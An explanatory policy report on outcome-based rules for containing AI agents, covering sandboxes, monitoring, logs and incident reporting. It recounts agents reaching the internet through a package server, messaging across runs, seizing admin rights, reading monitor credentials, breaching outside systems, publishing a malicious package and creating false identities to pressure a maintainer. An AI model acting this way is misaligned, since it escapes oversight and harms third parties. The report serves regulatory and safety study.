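# Outcome-based requirements for containing AI agents: verified containment, monitoring, incident reporting and logs

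## What is an outcome-based requirement, and what does containing an AI agent mean?

An outcome-based requirement states the result an organisation must achieve and lets it choose how. Building codes, pollution limits and workplace safety laws all contain such requirements. An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, taking actions over many steps with limited human supervision. Containing an agent means limiting what it can reach and change, using methods that do not depend on the model's cooperation.

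*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares cases in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached real systems outside the limits of their tests. A regulator that wants to prevent such events can name the controls an organisation must install, or it can state the result the organisation must achieve and ask for proof. The organisation may be the developer that trains the model, the evaluator that tests it, or the deployer that puts the agent to use.

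### An agent and its surroundings

A language model on its own only produces text. *SkVM* (2026) describes the loop that turns it into an agent: the model receives a task, reasons about what to do, issues a tool call such as a command or a file read, observes the result, and reasons again until the task is done. The model never accesses files or the network directly. Software called the harness gives it the tools, passes on each call and returns the result. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that some authors use "scaffold" for what they assemble before a run, such as the system prompt and the tool definitions, and reserve "harness" for the software that executes the run. This report uses "harness" for both, because the software keeps rebuilding the assembled contents as the agent works.

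*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) describes a small real example of containment. The researchers asked a coding agent to reproduce software vulnerabilities in ten tasks. Its four tools let it read files, create files, edit files and run shell commands. The agent worked inside a container, a packaged environment that the operating system keeps apart from the rest of the machine. The container had no compiler, no Python interpreter and no route to the internet. It could reach only two servers. One ran the model, and the other ran the agent's test inputs against two builds of the target program and returned the output.

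The container and its network rules make up the sandbox. Sandboxes restrict file access, outgoing network traffic, the programs an agent can run and the computing resources it can use, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts agents in the style of OpenAI's Codex, which run each task in its own cloud sandbox, with Anthropic's Claude Code, which offers a range of permission modes up to user approval of every tool call. An approval step acts in the harness, before a command starts. If the user approves a command that launches a script, the script's individual actions do not pass through the harness, so the sandbox has to stop the script from opening a connection.

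Suppose the researchers now want the agent to build software, and they add a package mirror, a server that holds copies of public software libraries for machines without internet access to install. They also give the agent a credential, a token that identifies it to the mirror. Many mirrors fetch a missing library from the public internet on request. The container still has no internet connection, but the agent's requests can now cause traffic to the internet. This makes the mirror an egress route, a route by which data or actions leave the agent's environment. If several agents can write to the mirror, they can also leave one another messages there. According to Raftari, OpenAI's agents used a shared package server in both ways in 2026.

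Other services can leak in the same way. Raftari lists domain-name lookups, cloud metadata services, logging endpoints and screenshot services among the routes a tester should try. Credentials also extend an agent's reach, because a token that other systems accept gives the agent access that no network diagram shows. Raftari therefore recommends credentials that are unique to each run, narrow in scope and quick to expire.

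### Containment is separate from alignment

Alignment, in this setting, concerns whether a model will try to cross a limit, and containment determines whether the attempt succeeds. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), joint guidance from the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends measures of both kinds. The guidance, which uses "super intelligence" where most writers use "AI", advises organisations to give agents instructions that define the task and its limits. It separately advises them to restrict network access, where possible to a strict allowlist (a list of permitted destinations, with everything else refused), and to route the remaining traffic through a monitored gateway. The allowlist restricts an agent's traffic even if the model ignores its instructions.

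Ziv Karliner, who heads a company that sells agent security, illustrates the difference in a 2026 commentary for SC Media with an agent that reconciles invoices. Karliner would let the agent read financial records and propose corrections, but would require separate authorisation to change a supplier's bank details, even if the agent concludes that the change would resolve a discrepancy. The tools and access controls have to enforce that distinction because a prompt cannot.

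Raftari puts the same idea as a formula. For each action *a* that the agent proposes, a checkpoint outside the model computes:

Allow(*a*) = [*a* is a permitted action] × [its target is on the allowlist] × [risk(*a*) is below a threshold] × [the authorisation is still valid]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so a single failed condition blocks the action. The formula does not include the model's reasons. It can be hard to apply. A checkpoint can read the target of "connect to this server" directly, but "run this script" may hide a dozen targets. Somebody also has to decide how to score risk.

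Where a control runs also matters. The coding agent in the example had a two-hour time limit, which the researchers enforced inside the container. That is adequate for comparing models, but it would be weak as a containment measure because an agent that gained control of the container might be able to switch the limit off.

Alignment still matters. Google said that its Gemini model stopped in each of the three cases in which it had entered a real organisation's systems, which is better than carrying on, but it stopped after it had got in. Containment also has to cover cases where the problem starts outside the model. An outsider may plant instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, a technique known as prompt injection. NIST, NSA and CISA exclude the resulting actions from their definition of a control incident, which covers significant actions that nobody instructed and that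 breach the limits on an agent's task or on human oversight. The network boundary has to block a forbidden connection whether or not an outsider's instructions caused it.

### One aim, three kinds of rule

The US National Academies, which advise the government on scientific questions, published a study of high-hazard industries in 2018. Its chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* classifies rules by whether they command a means or an end, and by whether they target one contributor to a problem or the problem as a whole. A prescriptive requirement specifies the means, such as a particular type of valve, while an outcome-based requirement specifies the end, such as a ceiling on sulphur dioxide emissions. A management-based requirement obliges the firm to analyse its own risks, plan its own controls and document them. It commands these management steps but lets the firm choose the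 technical measures, such as the type of valve.

The terms "outcome-based" and "performance-based" vary in meaning, so what a rule requires is a better guide than its label. The National Academies list "outcome-based" beside liability for accidents, and "performance-based" under both measured results and management programmes. *Performance-based regulation*, a glossary entry from the US nuclear regulator, defines the term to cover any rule that focuses on results rather than a prescribed process. Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a presentation of the study's findings, calls the usual labelling inconsistent and misleading.

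Take the aim that an agent must not reach systems outside its task. A drafter could write it in each form:

| Kind of requirement | Possible wording | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Run the agent in a container with no internet connection. Let it contact only servers on a written allowlist. | The container's network settings, and whether they match the list |
| Outcome-based | The agent must be unable to reach any system other than those named for its task, even if it tries. | The results of attempts to get out from the agent's position, and traffic records from a point the agent cannot alter |
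| Management-based | Before each type of run, identify the routes by which the agent could reach other systems, choose and test controls for them, and name the person responsible. | The written analysis, the test records, and evidence that staff followed the plan |

The three kinds of rule treat the package mirror differently. An organisation can comply with the prescriptive rule without achieving its aim. The container has no internet connection and the mirror is on the list, but the mirror fetches whatever the agent requests. This arrangement breaches the outcome-based rule, but the inspector learns of it only if a tester thinks to try the mirror. The management-based rule requires the organisation to look for such routes itself. An inspector can check whether the organisation's analysis includes the mirror, but even a careful analysis may describe a control that does not work.

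Outcome-based rules are also attractive where machines act in place of people. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that such a rule requires only a judgment about whether the outcome was achieved, and that the test is the same for an AI decision as for a human one. A duty of "reasonable care" is harder to apply to an AI system, because courts judge a person's care against that of other people and have no similar comparison for AI. The argument depends on a precisely defined outcome. To make "outside its task" precise, somebody has to write down which systems the task includes, and whether the public library site behind the mirror is one of them. Raftari proposes a signed, machine-readable list for each run, with the authorised targets, prohibited destinations, permitted kinds of data, allowed actions and an expiry date.

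The difference between requiring a result and requiring a particular control can also be small. A US court observed in 1988, in a passage that the Mercatus Center quotes, that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring lights. Coglianese makes the general point that if only one method can currently achieve an end, a rule that states the end gives no more freedom than one that names the method. For example, the rule "No network traffic may leave the container" in practice requires disconnection, although it is worded as an outcome.

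### Three levels at which to set the outcome

A drafter who chooses an outcome-based rule must still decide which outcome to specify. The rule can require that no harm occurs, that the agent reaches nothing beyond its permitted systems, or that a violation is stopped within a set time. The National Academies give examples from other fields that roughly correspond to these three outcomes: avoiding a transportation accident, keeping emissions below a limit, and showing that everyone can leave a building in a designated time.

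Nobody can check before a run that no harm will occur, partly because harm depends on things the organisation does not control, such as whether a stray request reaches an unused address or a hospital's server. Testers can deliberately attack a boundary with decoy systems on the far side, but they cannot injure outsiders to find out whether injury is possible. A clean record helps less than it seems to, since, as Coglianese notes, regulators of industries with rare, severe accidents struggle to measure whether their rules reduce the risk at all. A no-harm rule therefore works through the threat of penalties afterwards. That threat can prompt precautions, but the National Academies warn that firms may underestimate their liability, that bankruptcy limits what they pay, and that penalties alone may be unacceptable where the harm could be catastrophic.

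An AI agent can cause harm even when its boundary holds. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a finding from a NIST workshop on AI incidents that a technically secure system can still cause harm through incorrect outputs or unsafe decisions. The coding agent might never leave its container and still write a flaw into software that a company then ships. A boundary can also fail without causing damage. Google reportedly judged that the organisations Gemini entered had suffered none. A boundary rule closes one path to harm, and a tester can examine that path before anything goes wrong. The result holds only for the routes the tester tried and the configuration on that day. If an engineer adds a mirror the next morning, the result no longer applies, which is why Raftari wants connectivity verified before and during every run.

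For a time limit the natural check is a drill. The organisation stages a violation and measures how long the alert, the decision and the shutdown take. Raftari would compare these delays with the shortest time in which the agent could do damage, under a realistic workload and with several runs going at once. The condition is:

time to alert + time to decide + time to stop < shortest time to harm

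If one request through the mirror can send confidential data away, the right-hand side of the inequality may be a second or less, and a human reviewer who needs five minutes cannot satisfy it. Raftari concludes that for such actions the system must pause the agent before it crosses the boundary. A time limit suits violations that build up slowly, such as an agent probing one server after another.

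### Four duties that depend on one another

Four duties follow from the aim of containment. Verified containment means the organisation has tested or proved the limits on its agent and holds evidence another party can examine. Minimum monitoring means people or automated systems watch the agent closely enough to notice when it breaches a limit or tries to. Preserved logs are records that let an investigator reconstruct what the agent did, stored so that later changes can be detected. Incident reporting means telling affected parties and authorities about control incidents, and possibly about near misses. NIST, NSA and CISA define near misses as events that did not become incidents but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so.

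Each duty covers a gap left by another. Suppose the agent discovers that the mirror will forward requests to the internet. Containment has failed, but nobody knows until a monitor at the gateway detects an unfamiliar destination and halts the run. The logs show which request got through, which credential the agent used and whether agents in other runs had found the same route. The mirror's supplier and other organisations that use the product then learn of the flaw from an incident report.

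After an incident, the sequence returns to containment. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the three agencies advise organisations to check that the monitors, logging, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent. They also advise verifying that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's recorded steps, which requires logs.

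Containment must also cover monitors and logs, because an agent that can edit its log or disable its monitor can defeat two requirements at once. The agencies therefore advise organisations to keep agents from accessing or interfering with either. Incident reports are only as complete as the records behind them. Anthropic's first review of its test sessions in 2026 omitted some sessions, and the company found one incident only when it went back to them. An organisation with poor monitoring will report few incidents, so a regulator cannot tell from a low number of reports alone whether containment is working or monitoring is poor.

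## Which incidents in 2026 showed that containment can fail?

Between January and July 2026, AI agents under test acted without authorisation against real organisations and people. The limits on them failed in different ways. OpenAI's agents broke through a boundary the company had built. In tests of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, the assumed boundary did not exist. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access, as had OpenAI with an agent that got into an Australian government health portal.

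### OpenAI's agents defeated a boundary

The best-documented case is the intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described it in a technical report in August. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find software flaws and build working attacks on them. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that its products use to block dangerous cyber activity. The agents' containers had no direct internet connection and got their software from a shared internal package server. OpenAI assumed that the server would only supply packages.

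That assumption had begun to fail two months earlier. On 8 May an agent in a training run could not open the files its task required, and it tried unsuccessfully to make the package server fetch them. Four days later another agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file, and agents in separate runs began to exchange messages there. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of the messages and some of the forbidden internet access around that time.

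Agents gained administrator rights on the package server on 26 June. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert after agents scanned the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server to pass messages and reach other machines, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents' heavy use of the server caused an outage on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage found unauthorised accounts and software. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement server. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the messages at that stage.

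The replacement server went into service on 6 July with the known routes blocked. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but this did not show that the repair had worked. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the new server, and in the following days they exploited further, previously unknown flaws in it.

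The agents then found Hugging Face users' login tokens that were already exposed online. Agents posted such tokens on the package server, where other runs could use them. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They were looking for answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

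Impossible tasks contributed to the incident. OpenAI's version of the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about different activity, by agents inside its own infrastructure. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

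The alert of 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, but responders were too slow and only began to stop the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, and took control of a machine outside their container. The earlier alert, on 27 June, left two weeks to act before the intrusion into Hugging Face began, but the run was allowed to continue.

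### Anthropic and Google relied on a boundary that was missing

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own tests for similar events. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice machine to retrieve hidden text. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, supplied the environment. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open after a misunderstanding between the two companies.

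In the first incident, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. The model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the target as real.

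A monitor would have had plenty of time and material to work with in these runs. According to a later Anthropic assessment, each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. PyPI's automated security systems removed the package, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until Anthropic's review in July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

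Anthropic's first search also missed an incident from January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems in another exercise from the same partner. The search had left out a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

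Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real organisations in May, also during an evaluation by Irregular. Google has published no technical report, so this account relies on press statements that Raftari collected. The test environment was supposed to be closed but had an internet connection. In one case, the fictional target again shared a real company's name, and Gemini guessed a password. In the other two, it used credentials it had found in public repositories. It is not publicly known who first noticed the intrusions or whether anyone saw warning signs during the tests. Raftari cautions that Irregular's involvement in both these and the Anthropic incidents does not establish that they had the same technical cause.

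Trying to open an ordinary website from the agent's machine could have exposed the missing boundary in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating internet routes before the tests could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. At OpenAI, similar attempts to connect failed on 6 July, but the boundary was breached less than two days later. An organisation in OpenAI's position needs a tester who can attack the permitted services about as skilfully as the agent can. Checking for open connections takes less effort than this, and even a skilled tester may miss a flaw.

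### Some agents had internet access by design

A network boundary cannot keep an agent off the internet if its task requires internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times across seven models. It switched off the developers' cyber filters and left the internet open so that agents could download tools. The only remaining limit was the scope of the task, which AISI expected the models to respect. It did not tell them to avoid using the internet against outsiders, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

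AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious sequence, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and created false identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, and the sandbox kept the agents separate from AISI's other systems.

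On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team saw data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, and staff terminated all the runs within an hour. AISI responded much faster than OpenAI did, but its general security monitoring caught the traffic only after the agent had acted against outsiders. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran. It also concedes that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

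During an internal evaluation on 18 June, an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on public spending on medicine when a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance programme, refused it some information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent found a way around the blocks. The limit that failed was the Australian government's access control on the portal. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, the agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI says that the agent viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that a review found no evidence of access to patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor.

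The portal's refusals were a warning sign, because an agent that keeps trying after a refusal produces a pattern that a monitor could detect, but nobody acted on it. OpenAI discovered the event in August, during the wider review of agent activity that followed the Hugging Face intrusion. The government had not detected it, and its investigation will examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

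### The delays

The table lists the dates for 2026. The OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI dates come mainly from the organisations' own accounts. The Medicare and Gemini dates come from statements reported in the press or relayed by Raftari.

| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI's alert 19 July, link found 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face 16 July; OpenAI 21 July |
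| Anthropic, first three incidents | Earliest in April | 24 July | 27 July; one organisation not yet reached on 30 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Given, but date not stated | 9 September |
| Google's Gemini | May | Not stated | Given; Irregular described a notification in late July | September, in the press |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub before publication; exact date not stated | 4 August |
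| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 24 September |

AISI's report shows no publication date, so the date in the table comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The date of Anthropic's fourth incident comes from Infosecurity Magazine.

The Australian government learned of the Medicare access 84 days after it happened. OpenAI took between 10 and 40 of those days to report the activity after finding it, depending on when in August it did so. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI emailed the notice to a public mailbox for disclosures, and Services Australia, which received it, took another five days to pass it to the national cybersecurity centre.

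Anthropic's delay, by contrast, came from late detection. The company notified the affected organisations three days after it found the first three incidents, but the earliest of those had gone unnoticed since April. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened the wait in Canberra but would hardly have helped Anthropic's victims.

### Were these engineering failures?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun regards the incidents as engineering failures, and much of the evidence supports him. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. At OpenAI, many runs shared one credential for the package server, and staff let an evaluation continue after an alert. AISI left internet access open without monitoring built for the test. A competent engineer could have fixed each of these problems without changing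 the model.

Anthropic first gave a similar diagnosis, saying in July that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures because the models had treated real systems as part of a simulation. It revised that view in September after re-running the models from points in the original transcripts with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped by itself continued its attack in most of the re-runs, so it may have stopped by chance the first time. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took comparable actions roughly 30% of the time.

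OpenAI also attributes its incident partly to training. The research model behind most of the intrusion had been rewarded in training for exploiting its environment when the intended tools did not work, and this behaviour became more frequent over one of the training runs. AISI found that impossible tasks do not fully explain its results either, since some agents went out of bounds even though they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly.

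The engineering diagnosis therefore explains how the agents got through, but not fully why they tried. Knowing how they got through may be enough to write a rule for a closed test environment, because a sound boundary stops an attempt whatever its cause. It is less useful in the Medicare case, because OpenAI could not have disconnected an agent whose job was to search the web and had no control over the portal's defences. OpenAI could have restricted which sites the agent visited or what it sent to them, or stopped it after a refusal, but each of those controls would have had to distinguish a legitimate request from an intrusion.

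### What the record leaves out

Most of these agents ran without the protections that commercial products have. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, its production harness and instructions can cut a model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the level under its usual test instructions. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its first three incidents. These claims, which come from the companies themselves, suggest that ordinary products are safer than the agents in these tests, but they do not show how often a deployed agent crosses a boundary.

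These counts do not establish how often such incidents occur. Anthropic's first review found six offending runs in 141,006, or about 0.004%, while AISI found ten in 122, or about 8%. The second rate is roughly 1,900 times the first, although both sets of runs include Mythos 5. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude might have had internet access, whereas AISI counted runs of a single hard challenge in which agents were guaranteed access. AISI's runs were also not independent, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online.

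The companies involved wrote most of the detailed accounts of these incidents. OpenAI brought in outside investigators, and Anthropic and AISI have arranged outside reviews. Google has not named the model version or the organisations that Gemini entered. Australia's forensic investigation of the Medicare portal is still under way. The list of cases is also incomplete, because ITPro reports that OpenAI disclosed six more instances of misaligned agent behaviour in the week before the Medicare news.

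## Why state the required result instead of the control?

A rule requiring disconnection from the internet would have prevented Anthropic's and Google's incidents, but it could not have applied to the OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal while searching the web. Whether a regulator should specify the control or the result therefore depends partly on the kind of agent. It also depends on how well anyone can measure the result and whether the regulator can judge the evidence organisations submit.

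### The case for stating the result

A named control can go out of date faster than a regulator can amend the rule that names it. A rule written in early 2026 might well have listed as good practice OpenAI's use of isolated containers that got their software from an internal server. Agents had found a way through that setup by 26 May. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung, Carlier and colleagues, 2024), a paper on regulating the most advanced AI systems, argues that specific rules give more certainty and are easier to enforce, but date quickly and encourage box-ticking.

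Developers also know more about their systems than a regulator does. They can inspect the network, read the transcripts and rerun a failed test, while a regulator often sees only a description. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices. The incidents of 2026 weaken this argument, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both wrong about their own test environments. But both companies could have discovered their mistakes, and an outcome-based rule gives them a reason to check, because a mistaken belief about the network would not excuse a breach.

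Agents also differ in what they need access to. The coding agent described earlier needed only a model server and a test server. An agent that reconciles invoices needs a company's accounts, and a research agent needs the open web. A list of controls covering all of them would have to be very general, or it would need a separate schedule for each type of agent, including each new type.

Finally, stating the required result keeps the organisation responsible for achieving it. If a rule lists controls instead, an organisation can install them all without considering what else is needed, and the regulator becomes responsible for any gap in the list. For example, the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA names four layers to monitor: the model, the harness, the host machine and the network. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by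 an executive of the security company Mitiga, objects that the list omits identity, meaning the accounts, access grants and tokens through which a deployed agent acts. A security vendor has an interest in finding such gaps, but this one is real. If a law adopted the four layers as a checklist, an organisation could overlook a misused token and still comply. A law that required the organisation to detect an agent that leaves its task would make it responsible for missing the token.

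OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. That would place the duty on whoever can act on it, but it would also spread the duty well beyond OpenAI, and a user who rents an agent may have little power to contain it.

### The case against

An outcome-based rule works only if somebody can tell whether an organisation has achieved the outcome. Serious escapes are rare, so a year without one is little evidence of containment, and a regulator has to rely on tests, which organisations can prepare for. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) discusses Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. On the road, some of those cars emitted up to 40 times the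 permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The regulator had measured the required result only under conditions that the manufacturer could predict. A developer that knows which escape routes an inspector will try could, without committing any comparable fraud, close those routes and leave others open.

Good tests are also expensive, because the testers must be about as skilled as the agent and must repeat the tests after each significant change. A large developer can pay for this, but a small company that wants to run one agent may prefer to be told what to install.

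Ambiguous regulation depresses spending on security, according to investment research cited by the International Center for Law & Economics. *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber*, a Tech Policy Press article by two writers with experience in government and industry, reports that engineers and product leaders "want clear rules, not endless ambiguity". Neither source concludes that governments should dictate technology. The center prefers stable definitions backed by technical standards to prescriptive mandates, and it points to trade secret law, where a duty to take "reasonable measures" guides companies without specifying the measures. Much of the uncertainty comes from vague outcomes, and a regulator can reduce it by defining the outcome more precisely.

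A weak regulator may also accept documents as proof. In its comparison of national approaches, the International Center for Law & Economics finds that monitoring gaps in Singapore can persist even in organisations that have formally adopted security standards. Documents are hard to judge, too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses 65 weighted criteria to assess what the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies commit them to. Those criteria cover only the companies' promises, so an official who also had to check whether the companies kept those promises would have far more to do.

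### Pipelines: from a list of measures to an approved plan

In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Colonial's pipeline carries a large share of the fuel used on the US east coast. The attack hit the company's business network, but Colonial shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution. Until then, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the federal agency responsible for pipeline security, had relied on voluntary guidelines.

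That July, TSA ordered the operators of the most critical pipelines to adopt specific measures by set dates. Operators complained that many of the measures suited office computers better than the equipment that runs pumps and valves, where installing a software update can require stopping the flow. In July 2022, TSA replaced the order with Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02C, which it called performance-based.

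The new directive stated several results that operators had to achieve. They had to divide their networks so that pipeline control systems could keep running safely if the business network was compromised, which addressed the weakness that the Colonial attack had exposed. They also had to keep unauthorised users out of critical systems, detect threats continuously and reduce the risk from unpatched software. The directive still named some controls. For example, it asked for multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) but accepted alternatives that reduced the risk to a comparable degree.

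TSA required each operator to write an implementation plan for achieving these results and submit it for approval. TSA then inspected the operator against the approved plan, so the stated outcome in effect produced a separate set of prescriptive requirements for each company. Operators also had to assess whether their measures worked, including by reviewing the design of their networks at least every two years. In 2023 TSA began requiring operators to assess all the measures over a three-year cycle.

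In the pipeline case, TSA abandoned its list after about a year, which supports the argument that set-ups vary too much for one list. The case also shows that an outcome-based approach demands a lot of the regulator, whose staff must read each plan and recognise a bad one. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that TSA's pipeline security branch had shrunk from 14 staff in 2013 to one in 2014, before recovering to six. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, called for better tracking and follow-up of the 2021 directives. TSA proposed in 2024 to make the outcome-based approach permanent, which suggests that the agency and the industry found it workable. There is little public evidence on whether the approach reduced successful attacks.

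### Payment cards: two ways to meet one standard

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to organisations that handle card data, and the card companies enforce it mainly through contracts. For years it was a detailed list of controls, and an organisation could depart from one only if it had a legitimate reason and could compensate in another way. Version 4.0, published in March 2022, added a "customized approach", which an organisation may choose without showing that it could not follow the listed control.

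For example, the ordinary "defined approach" requires passwords to have at least 12 characters, or eight if the system cannot handle 12, and to include both letters and numbers. The standard also states the rule's objective, which is that an attacker should not be able to discover a password by guessing in bulk. Under the customized approach, an organisation can meet that objective with a different control.

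The organisation then has to produce much more evidence. It documents the control, analyses the risk, tests whether the control works and keeps monitoring it. An outside assessor, who may not have helped design the control, devises and carries out a separate test of it. Merchants that assess themselves cannot use the customized approach, and the standard excludes some requirements from it, such as the ban on keeping certain card-verification data after a payment has gone through.

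These conditions address most objections to outcome-based rules. A small shop can follow the list, while a large company that wants to choose its own controls must prove that they work. The assessor has to test the control as well as read its documentation. There is little public data on how many organisations have chosen the customized approach or whether they suffer fewer breaches, so the standard is more useful as an example of how to write such a rule than as evidence of how well it works.

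Naming controls makes an inspection easier, but an inspection only shows whether the controls are in place at that time. Verizon's *Payment Security Report* series found that the share of organisations meeting every requirement on the list at an interim check fell from 55.4% in 2016 to 27.9% in 2019, then rose to 43.4% in 2020. Many organisations that had passed an assessment later let their controls lapse. Passing also did not guarantee safety. The retailer Target said it had been certified as compliant in September 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing the details of roughly 40 million cards from its systems.

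### New Zealand's leaky homes

New Zealand's Building Act 1991 is the best-known example of an outcome-based rule that went wrong. It replaced detailed local bylaws with a national code that stated how a building should perform. Roofs and outer walls had to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage. The parts that held a building up generally had to last at least 50 years. A builder could follow an "acceptable solution", a published design that officials had to accept as compliant, or propose an alternative. A local council or licensed private certifier approved the plans if it had reasonable grounds to believe the building would comply, then inspected the work.

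During the 1990s, builders in New Zealand put up many houses with smooth, sealed cladding, little or no roof overhang, and no drained gap behind the outer wall. Water that got in through a crack or a badly fitted window could not easily get out, and many of the houses had untreated timber frames, which rotted. An inspector could not see the problem by looking at a finished wall, and nobody could tell on the day of approval whether the frame would last 50 years. In 2009, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected, with a plausible range from 22,000 to 89,000, and put the cost at NZ$11.3 billion.

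Peter May (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, treats the crisis as a failure of accountability. The new system gave builders and designers more freedom but, in his account, did too little to hold them to the result. Liability did not make up for this, because building companies often dissolved before the damage appeared, leaving homeowners and councils to pay for much of the repair work. A rule that leaves responsibility with the operator depends on the operator still existing, and having money, when the failure is discovered.

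The failure had causes beyond the wording of the code. A national standard permitted untreated timber, and the acceptable solution for durability came to cite that standard, which gave the timber official approval. The listed route therefore failed along with the flexible one. Vancouver had a similar crisis with leaky apartment buildings in the same period, under a more prescriptive code. Both places had wet climates, new building styles and inspectors who missed the danger.

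New Zealand kept its performance-based code, which states the required result, but the government concluded that builders needed better instructions and closer checks. The Building Act 2004 introduced licences for building practitioners and required councils to gain accreditation before they could approve plans. Officials also brought back treated timber and wrote a more detailed acceptable solution for outer walls, which called for a drained cavity in riskier designs.

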